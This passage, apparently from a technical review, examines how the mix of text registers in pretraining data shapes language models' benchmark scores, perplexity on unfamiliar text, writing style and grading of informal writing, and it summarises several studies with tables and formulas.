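| How-to | 100 billion | 44.7% | 27.0% |
| Narrative | 545 billion | 44.1% | 27.4% |
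| Informational description | 695 billion | 43.7% | 31.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 314 billion | 43.1% | 27.7% |
| Spoken | 32 billion | 42.2% | 28.5% |
| News (part of Narrative) | 404 billion | 41.8% | 28.6% |
| Informational persuasion | 421 billion | 39.3% | 25.8% |
| Machine-translated text | 306 billion | 37.4% | 26.6% |
| Lyrical | 20 billion | 35.8% | 25.8% |

The random sample scored higher than every main register, so variety seems to help. Apart from the three lowest, the main registers scored within 2.5 points of one another. Each score comes from a single training run, so the order of registers with similar scores, such as transcripts and news, could easily change in a second run.

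News makes up about three quarters of the Narrative tokens, yet training on the full Narrative register gave a score 2.4 points higher than training on news alone. The rest of the register includes personal blogs, which may be better training text than news, as measured by these tests. But the gap could also come from variety, since most of the mixed sets in this experiment did better than their parts.

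The high score for Opinion surprised the researchers. That register combines reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, and they did not train a model on any of these separately, so the results don't show how each one performs. The results don't show how recipes perform either, because they are only one part of How-to.

### How the weight of one benchmark changes the ranking

The MMLU column comes from two different averages in the study's appendix. The testing software treats each MMLU subject as a separate test, so MMLU supplies 57 of its 65 scores. Myntti and colleagues recalculated the average with MMLU counted once. If A is their average, B the software's average, M the MMLU score and S the sum of the other eight scores, then

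9A = M + S and 65B = 57M + S

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

M = (65B − 9A) / 56

The informational model had the highest score of the 19 models on the software's average, at 33.4%, ahead of the best mixture (33.2%), FineWeb (33.1%) and the random sample of HPLT v2 (32.8%). The finding that no main register beats the full mix therefore depends on how much weight MMLU gets in the average.

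Counting MMLU once is more sensible, because the software's average gives it 88% of the weight and even the best model scored less than seven points above guessing on it. But weighting the nine benchmarks equally is also a choice, and adding a tenth on dialogue or songwriting could change the ranking again.

The results for individual benchmarks differ just as much.

| Register | Strongest on | Weakest on |
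|---|---|---|
| How-to | PIQA, HellaSwag | MMLU, CommonsenseQA |
| Informational description | MMLU, both ARC tests | Low to middling on the rest |
| Narrative | SIQA, WinoGrande | ARC Challenge |
| Opinion | WinoGrande, SIQA, CommonsenseQA | |
| Lyrical | None | All nine |

How-to text probably helps with PIQA because both are about handling physical objects. The evidence that narrative teaches social reasoning is weaker. On SIQA, even the models that improved most gained only about three points during training, so the differences between registers are small.

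These results give developers who test a filter on PIQA a reason to keep recipes, and those who test it on MMLU a reason to prefer encyclopedia articles.

### Why the lyrical model did so badly

The lyrical model had only 20 billion training tokens, so it went through them about five times. Earlier work that Myntti and colleagues cite suggests that up to four passes do little harm. The lyrical model exceeded that number, while the spoken model stayed below it with 3.1 passes.

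Repetition is unlikely to be the main cause, though. The lyrical model already had the lowest score of the 19 after two billion tokens, only a tenth of its text, and the researchers report that it did poorly throughout the first passes. It gained 3.5 points over the whole run, while the spoken model gained 8.2.

A more likely explanation is that lyrics contain little of what the benchmarks test. Myntti and colleagues also point out that none of the nine tests measures poetic ability. The model trained only on songs and poems was bad at science questions, but none of the mixtures included lyrics, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a general model gets worse when a filter removes its songs.

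### Whether discussion and speech made the mixtures worse

Each mixture contained equal parts of its registers. The first combined How-to, Description and the pages labelled both How-to and Informational, and each of the others added one more register. In the table, "average of the parts" is the mean score of the models trained on each of the mixture's registers alone.

| Mixture | Share of each part | Average of the parts | Actual score | MMLU (calculated) |
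|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sets | 33% | 45.4% | 46.6% | 29.8% |
| With opinion | 25% | 45.3% | 47.5% | 30.9% |
| With narrative | 20% | 45.0% | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| With discussion | 17% | 44.7% | 46.4% | 30.2% |
| With spoken text | 14% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 30.3% |

The second and third mixtures beat FineWeb, which scored 46.6%, even though their text had been filtered far less. All five mixtures beat the random sample of HPLT v2, and none included advertising or machine-translated text, which make up about a quarter of the HPLT v2 tokens with a single main label. Leaving these out may explain much of the gain over the random sample, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

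Myntti and colleagues report a significant drop in the score when they added discussion and spoken text to the mixture. Adding discussion lowered the score by 0.9 points, but then adding spoken text raised it by 0.1. That rise is too small to be meaningful, and it gives no sign that transcripts do harm.

The researchers acknowledge two possible explanations for the drop. Discussion and speech might damage the abilities that the benchmarks measure, or they might only displace text from stronger registers. Each original register's share fell from 20% to 14% between the third mixture and the fifth.

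The average of the registers' individual scores gives a rough way to tell these apart. Adding both registers lowered that average by 0.7 points and the actual score by 0.8, so nearly all of the drop is about what we would expect from giving two weaker registers a share of the text. Adding opinion was the exception, since it raised the score by 0.9 points even though the average fell slightly.

This comparison assumes that mixing helps about equally in every mixture, which is only roughly true. A better test would keep the third mixture's 20 billion tokens from each register and add 20 billion tokens of discussion. A control model would get 20 billion more tokens of the original mixture instead. If the model with added discussion did worse than the control but no worse than a model trained on the third mixture alone, discussion would be less useful than the other text but not harmful.

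The drop also depends on the benchmarks. Adding discussion raised the testing software's own MMLU average from 29.6% to 30.2%.

The fifth mixture scored almost the same as FineWeb. Interviews and speeches made up one seventh of it, about 13 times their share of the HPLT v2 tokens with a single main label. A developer could apparently use a far larger share of transcripts than a crawl contains and still match a well-known filtered corpus on tests that contain no conversation.

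### News in Norway

Myntti and colleagues note that their result for news differs from an earlier finding. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) measured what newspapers and books contribute to Norwegian models so that the government could consider paying the writers. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on text without publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers, then continued its training on one type of text at a time.

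| Added text | Average change from the original model |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

The two findings are compatible because a kind of text can be a poor sole source of training data and still add something useful to a broad mixture. The Turku news model was trained only on news, while the Norwegian model had already been trained on websites, government reports and Wikipedia before newspapers were added.

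The Norwegian newspaper text came from a large National Library archive and from publishers, whereas the Turku researchers used whatever a classifier had labelled as news in a web crawl. Some of the 28 Norwegian tests, such as those based on professional reviews and a quiz dataset from the broadcaster NRK, may also favour models trained on newspaper text.

The size of the gains is uncertain because the models with added text trained for 10,000 more steps than the original, and the study has no control model trained for those extra steps on more of the original text. Some of the 6.37% may come from longer training. The gap between newspapers and fiction is better evidence because both models had the same amount of extra training, though the fiction collection was smaller, so its text must have appeared more often during training.

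de la Rosa and colleagues also found that the model trained on fiction produced the most varied text, despite its lower overall score. They call for tests of creative writing and of understanding plots. As with the Turku lyrics, the usual tests could not show what this kind of writing is good for.

### Related experiments since 2024

No larger study seems to have trained models on one register at a time, as the Turku experiment did. The closest in design is *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text. Its developers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each source for 28 billion tokens and used the scores to decide how often to repeat that source in the final mixture. They found little relation between a source's size and its quality.

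They repeated one of their sources, the recipe site Foodista, six times, but it still made up only 0.012% of the final mixture. Foodista has about 20 million tokens, so it would have had to be repeated some 1,400 times to fill a test run of that length, and any score for it would be weak evidence about recipes. The lyrical model also shows that small registers are hard to judge this way.

Another approach is to leave out one kind of writing and see what gets worse. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) did this in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* while adapting a 1.35-billion-parameter model to Québec French. Every version used 30 million tokens, and the scores are averages of three runs.

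| Writing left out | Regional expressions | Reading comprehension | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 40.5 | 53.1 |
| Literature | 28.3 | 35.2 | 50.8 |
| News | 34.8 | 45.8 | 53.5 |
| Forums and social media | 34.9 | 41.9 | 65.0 |
| Speech and YouTube comments | 33.7 | 39.7 | 52.9 |
| Wikipedia | 33.8 | 40.3 | 57.3 |

Before this training, the model scored 27.5 on regional expressions, so literature accounted for nearly all of the gain. Fiction lowered the average in Norway, but here a collection of older literary works was the most useful source for one test. Khan and colleagues suggest that its older, richer vocabulary may explain this.

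Leaving out forums and social media raised the sentiment score by 12 points, which is stronger evidence against including discussion than the small drop in the Turku experiment. However, this evidence comes from only one test, and other kinds of writing again replaced the removed text. The reading test has 178 questions, so a five-point change is about nine questions. Speech and comments made up only about 3% of the collection, so leaving them out could hardly have had much effect.

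These experiments still did not test conversation. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a 135-million-parameter model on ten million words of conversation between children and their caregivers and compared it with a standard baseline.

The dialogue model scored 56% on a test of grammar, compared with 72% for the baseline. It scored 64% on a test of choosing a child's real reply over a random one of the same length, compared with 58% for the baseline. Guessing would score 50% on both tests. Whether dialogue looks like good or poor training text therefore depends on which test a developer uses.

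The reply test came from the same collection of conversations as the dialogue model's training text, which gave that model an advantage. Conversation with small children also differs greatly from interviews or forum threads. Even so, one would expect this reversal if the Turku ranking depends on what the benchmarks leave out.

### Choosing text to suit the test

Researchers at Apple and elsewhere trained more than 500 models in a much larger study of this dependence. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that quality has no meaning until a developer decides what the model is for. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to the questions in a benchmark and trained models on the highest-ranked pages. The table shows the results for seven-billion-parameter models.

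| Benchmark used to choose the text | PIQA score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 82.6% | 27.0% |
| MMLU | 74.1% | 53.0% |
| Ten benchmarks together | 81.3% | 48.9% |

A model trained on text chosen for PIQA scored close to chance on MMLU. The Turku model trained on how-to text had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, even though the Turku researchers selected text by register, without looking at any benchmark questions.

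Choosing text for all ten benchmarks avoided the worst trade-offs among them. In a longer training run, the model trained on this text led on those benchmarks with 66.5%, against 64.8% for a model trained on text from the DCLM quality classifier. But on 39 other benchmarks it scored lower, at 44.2% against 46.3%. Developers who choose text using a broad set of standard tests can therefore still pass over useful text.

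*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a similar trade-off at 3.33 billion parameters, but in only one direction. Text chosen for a group of three tests lowered scores on a group of seven by about 1.7 points compared with random text, while text chosen for the seven improved both groups. Some abilities evidently overlap, so a register could help on a test that seems unrelated to it.

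None of these studies measured how well a model tells a story. Johnson and colleagues propose mixing experiments to test how narrative text affects that ability, but leave them to future work. They also warn that adding more of a "narrative" source would not strengthen every aspect of storytelling equally.

The size of the models may also matter. In the Apple study, the smallest training runs did best with only the top 3% of the text, while runs of about 10²³ arithmetic operations did best with around 30%. Training the Turku models took about 10²¹ operations, for which the Apple study's formula gives a best share of roughly 7%. Larger models seem to benefit from more varied text, so including forum threads might do less harm as models grow. But the Apple result comes from ranking pages by their similarity to benchmarks, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether the same pattern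 holds for individual registers.

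## What the register mix teaches models to treat as normal language

A language model gives every possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of whatever comes next in the corpus, so text that resembles the corpus tends to get high probabilities and unfamiliar text low ones. A model trained on a corpus with few songs or forum threads could therefore treat such writing as unusual by giving it low probabilities.

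A model might predict registers that are rare in its training data less accurately, drift towards common ones in its own writing, and give rare ones low marks when someone uses it to grade or filter text. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a model could predict chatty forum posts very well and still write formal prose because its developers later trained it to.

### How much a small share matters

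The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. For a text of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the earlier ones.

In theory, a register can be very rare in training with almost no effect on this number. Imagine a model that has learned every register perfectly and only has to work out which one it is reading. It gives a text x the probability

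P(x) = Σₖ p(k) Pₖ(x)

where p(k) is the share of register k in the training text and Pₖ(x) is the probability that a specialist in that register would give. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for a text in register r

−ln P(x) ≤ −ln Pᵣ(x) − ln p(r)

The rarity of the register therefore adds at most −ln p(r) to the loss for the whole text. For a share of 0.5%, this limit is 5.3, which raises the perplexity of a 600-token lyric by at most 0.9%. If filtering cut the share to 0.1%, the perplexity increase would still be at most 1.2%.

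Real models do worse than this because they have to learn each register from examples. The number and variety of examples left after filtering therefore matter most. Half a percent of a trillion-token corpus is still five billion tokens, which may be plenty. A rule that removes some feature of writing altogether is much more harmful, because the model then has no examples of it to learn from.

### Paloma: six corpora, 546 kinds of text

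In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured perplexity on 546 sets of text, including 100 Reddit forums, 100 programming languages and many Wikipedia topics. They trained six one-billion-parameter models with the same tokenizer and settings, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. Three of the corpora (C4, its multilingual successor mC4 and RefinedWeb) came only from Common Crawl. The other three (Dolma, the Pile and RedPajama) added sources such as Wikipedia and academic papers.

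The web-only models did very badly on some kinds of text. On the arXiv papers in RedPajama, the C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171, far worse than guessing at random among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. On Dolma's academic papers, which overlap with the arXiv ones and cover similar subjects, its perplexity was 14. The difference is probably due in large part to C4's rule of discarding any page with a curly bracket, because RedPajama's version of the papers contains LaTeX, a typesetting code full of curly brackets.

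The RefinedWeb and mC4 models had similar gaps on Max, a programming language for music, where their perplexities were 21,652 and 1,409. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a single set of cleaning rules had removed certain kinds of language completely. The models with added sources improved much more steadily during training.

This is good evidence that filtering can leave a model unable to predict a kind of text, but LaTeX and code are extreme cases. An unpunctuated song still uses ordinary words in a mostly familiar order, so the loss is probably much smaller.

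Paloma compares different models on the same text, which is much more informative than comparing one model's perplexity on different registers, because some registers are harder to predict whatever the training data. In Paloma, short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexity and long threads from the forum 4chan had low perplexity, mostly because a long thread gives the model more context. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), a study of 16 genres, found that predictability varied more in conversation, video blogs and Reddit posts, where the topic often shifts.

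The same problem affects a more recent test with medical text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) presents the same facts in four registers. Their perplexity under one small model ranges from 8.6 for textbook prose to 62.0 for notes. Notes omit words that textbooks include, so they would be hard to predict even for a model trained on millions of them. The study relies only on the order of these figures, not their size.

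In one of Paloma's analyses, 5% of the vocabulary, mostly very common tokens, accounted for about half of the total loss. Average perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how well a model predicts a forum's slang.

Standard benchmarks might not reveal the problem either. Across the six models, the correlation between perplexity and HellaSwag scores had opposite signs for C4 and RedPajama text, so higher scores went with better prediction of one but worse prediction of the other. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a developer who chose among them by HellaSwag score could easily have picked one that predicts varied text badly.

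Wettig and colleagues' finding that quality classifiers raise perplexity on ordinary web text suggests the same, but no published study appears to compare models trained with and without the standard rules on songs, recipes, sermons or transcripts. Researchers could start with the Turku experiment, testing how well each model that Myntti and colleagues trained on a single register predicts unseen text from all the other registers.

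### What happens when whole sources are missing

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how removing text from the training data affects question answering rather than perplexity. They divided the Pile into nine categories and, for each category, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Pile without it. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 datasets. The table shows six of the categories.

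| Category removed | Share of the Pile | Average change in score | Change on questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −2.9% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | +1.0% |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −1.4% | +0.1% |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −1.2% | +3.9% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% | +2.9% |
| Social | 1% | +0.4% | +2.6% |

Removing books lowered the average more than removing PubMed, which is twice as large. But removing books slightly improved answers to questions about books, while removing Common Crawl made them worse. The web presumably contains enough stories and discussion of books to make up for the missing books. Each row is based on a single model, so a change of a point or two could be noise.

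Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 with a quality classifier that Google had used for two of its models. The classifier's reference texts were Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

| Share of C4 kept | Average change in score | Change on questions about books |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5% | −2.2% |
| 84% | +1.0% | −4.0% |
| 73% | +1.2% | −3.5% |
| 46% | +0.7% | −6.7% |

Filtering improved the average at every threshold but made answers about books worse, even though the classifier's reference texts included books. When the researchers instead removed the pages with the best scores, answers about books improved by 2.1% and the average fell by 3.1%. The filter may have removed informal storytelling that helps with questions about books, but the researchers did not test this.

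A separate experiment with toxic text shows a more direct effect of exposure. Models trained on heavily filtered text generated less toxic language but were worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning for that task.

### Whether models write in the common registers

Training on the filtered corpus produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train the base model to follow requests, often using people's ratings of its answers, and the result is called an instruction-tuned model. If filtering caused a drift in style, the drift should already appear in the base model's output.

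Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared the two kinds of model. They gathered 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts and television scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and had them generate 500 more in the same style. They then compared the results with the real continuations on 66 linguistic features from Biber's work.

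The base versions of Llama 3 used these features at close to human rates. The tuned versions and GPT-4o wrote dense prose full of nouns, even when continuing informal speech. GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "development") 2.1 times as often as people did, present participial clauses (such as "leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often, and the word "tapestry" 155 times as often.

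The tuned models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. The base models' vocabulary was much closer to that of the human texts, so word blocklists probably don't explain this difference. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that the choice of training text alone does not explain the change in style, and that instruction tuning plays a central role.

A simple linear classifier distinguished the base models' text from human writing with only about 75% accuracy, but a more flexible one usually exceeded 90%. The test also gave each model a long sample to imitate. A base model that has learned to write songs can continue one even if songs were rare in training, but without a prompt it should start one only about as often as songs occur in its corpus. Filtering could therefore change which registers a base model produces by default without changing how well it writes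 them.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar method with 16 models and six of Biber's dimensions, which are groups of features that tend to occur together. For each dimension d, they calculated

b(d) = mean difference between human and model continuations / standard error of the difference between two halves of human texts

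and combined the six values into one distance. The division is necessary because human writers also change style partway through a text.

A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts. Its average shift from them was about as large as the shift between two halves of the same human text. Most models used less involved, conversational language than the human writers and packed information more densely. They also spelled out references where a human writer would have relied on the situation, using words such as "here" or "yesterday".

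In a comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5, the tuned version shifted fiction much further than news or academic writing on the first two dimensions. The other version had also had some training on human feedback, so the comparison probably understates the effect of tuning.

The Czech results give some evidence that the training corpus affects how closely models match human style. All the models drifted further from human style in Czech than in English, and the best Czech result was barely better than the worst English one. Milička and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of Czech in the training data. Models might also drift in a rare register of English, but the effect should be much weaker because the register shares its vocabulary and grammar with the rest of the corpus.

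More recent work has tested models without giving them a passage to continue. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, described a situation to seven tuned models and asked for a suitable text. They then compared the spread of 67 features in human texts x and model texts y, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

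where k is a measure of similarity between two texts. The result is zero if the two sets have the same distribution of features, and it grows as texts within each set resemble one another more than they resemble texts in the other set.

All seven models' texts differed more from the human texts than two samples of human texts differed from each other. Conversation was much harder for the models than wikiHow's instructional articles, and every model wrote dialogue that was less involved than real talk. Including up to three human examples in the prompt generally helped only a little. Natural conversation is probably much rarer on the web than how-to articles, so these results fit the idea that models write rare registers badly. But Nieth and colleagues tested no base models, so instruction tuning could equally explain the results.

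A model can often produce patterns that are rare in its training data, so counting what survives a filter does not always predict what the model will write. Hamilton and Mimno's *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) studies the stock names, places and jobs in stories by current models, such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias. According to Reinhart's annotated reading list *llm style*, nearly 90% of the 20,000 stories the researchers generated contained such elements. In the data for Olmo 3, the elements appeared in only about 4% of the stories used after pretraining, and in fewer than one in a million of all training documents.

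According to the reading list, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned models on a collection of tweets, which greatly reduced the difference between the models' tweets and human ones. Developers can apparently correct much of the drift after pretraining, at least for tweets.

### Whether models mark down unfamiliar registers

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in non-native phrasing, while trying to keep the content the same. Two tuned models then graded every version out of 10, with explicit instructions to ignore style.

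| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant penalty for slang. The models could evidently recognise a correct answer in slang when there was a definite way to check it.

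The essay results are harder to interpret. The human graders scored each question once, so the study does not show whether they would also have marked the informal essays down. Rewriting an argument in slang may also weaken it. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate informal language with poor content because their training text is mostly formal, but did not test this explanation.

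Perplexity may link the training mix to such grades. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had models choose between pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. Most of the models favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, whether or not the model had written it. If rare registers have higher perplexity, models might give them lower grades for that reason.

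Later studies disagree about how much perplexity explains:

- *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that models favour answers from their own family of models, but accounting for predictability reduces the estimated effect by 61%.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still favoured their own answers when the researchers compared answers of similar perplexity, clearly so on a coding test and only slightly on a medical one.
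- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds little role for familiarity. Simply changing the stated author changed the scores of identical material.
- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) finds that perplexity only partly explains why models prefer answers in major languages.

All of these studies examine which answers models prefer, and none compares a song with an essay or a transcript with an article. Perplexity is at best part of the explanation, and its connection to the register mix is still a guess.

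The evidence about style is more direct for quality classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored their Wikipedia-style rewrites with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from NVIDIA. The average scores from the NVIDIA classifiers rose from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59, more than FineWeb-Edu's did. All three classifiers build on the same small language model, so they are not fully independent. Nait Saada and colleagues found that classifiers can pick up irrelevant features such as length.

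Large models can also be oversensitive when they label training data. In the FinerWeb-10BT project, Henriksson and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled mild expressions such as "shut up" as toxic. A filter based on such labels would remove lines from many ordinary arguments in forums and plays.

Few studies have tested verse. The closest evidence is the low scores that Deas and colleagues found for hip-hop lyrics. No study appears to have compared how people and classifiers rate the same songs, sermons or transcripts for their value as training text.

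A developer could at least ask a model to judge each genre by its own standards. *HSS-Synth* (2026), which describes training data for the humanities and social sciences, includes scoring instructions that vary by genre. A novel or a speech gets top marks for rich and appropriate emotion, and a news report gets them for restraint. Models may not follow such instructions reliably, since the essay graders did not fully follow theirs.

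### Books, forums, code and synthetic text

Few developers train a model only on a filtered crawl, so the crawl's register mix is not the mix the model learns from. Longpre and colleagues list the sources of several well-known early models. "Dialogue" here includes forums and social media.

| Model | Web | Books | Dialogue | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 99% | | | |
| GPT-3 | 82% | 16% | | |
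| LLaMA | 82% | 4.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| GLaM | 46% | 20% | 28% | |
| PaLM | 28% | 13% | 50% | 5% |

Web filtering could hardly have made dialogue rare in PaLM's training text, since half of that text was dialogue from other sources. For T5, though, filtering determined almost all of the register mix. Paloma's results also support adding sources, because the three models trained with curated text had none of the very large gaps found in the web-only models.

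Restoring a lost share takes surprisingly little text. If a register's share has fallen to p and the developer wants it back at q, the added text has to make up

a = (q − p) / (1 − p)

of the final corpus. In the WebOrganizer study, selection by FineWeb-Edu cut comment sections and forums from 8.3% to 4.4%. A developer could reverse that by adding forum text amounting to about 4% of the final corpus.

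The replacement may differ a lot from what the filter removed, though. A large archive of Reddit posts would restore the share of discussion but not the small hobby forums and comments on recipe blogs. Books bring back fiction and some poetry, but not personal blogs. Lyrics, recipes and sermons have no category in the list of sources, and a developer who wanted more of them would have to find and license collections.

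Synthetic text can shift the mix away from discussion. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that Su and colleagues, among others, had models paraphrase filtered web text in the style of Wikipedia. Such a paraphrase of a forum answer about a leaking tap keeps most of the information but drops the questions, jokes and first-person experience. If the paraphrase replaces the original, the corpus loses a piece of discussion that had survived every filter.

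Ordinary writers' use of AI may have a similar effect on future crawls. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Personal stories edited this way would pass the standard rules as easily as before, but the next model would learn a more impersonal version of the register from them.

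It is less clear whether synthetic training text makes a model's own style less human. Nieth and colleagues found that the Qwen models, whose developers used a lot of synthetic text, were among the closest to human writing, but so was Apertus, whose developers did not train it on other models' output. These models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one on the original threads and stories and one on the paraphrases.
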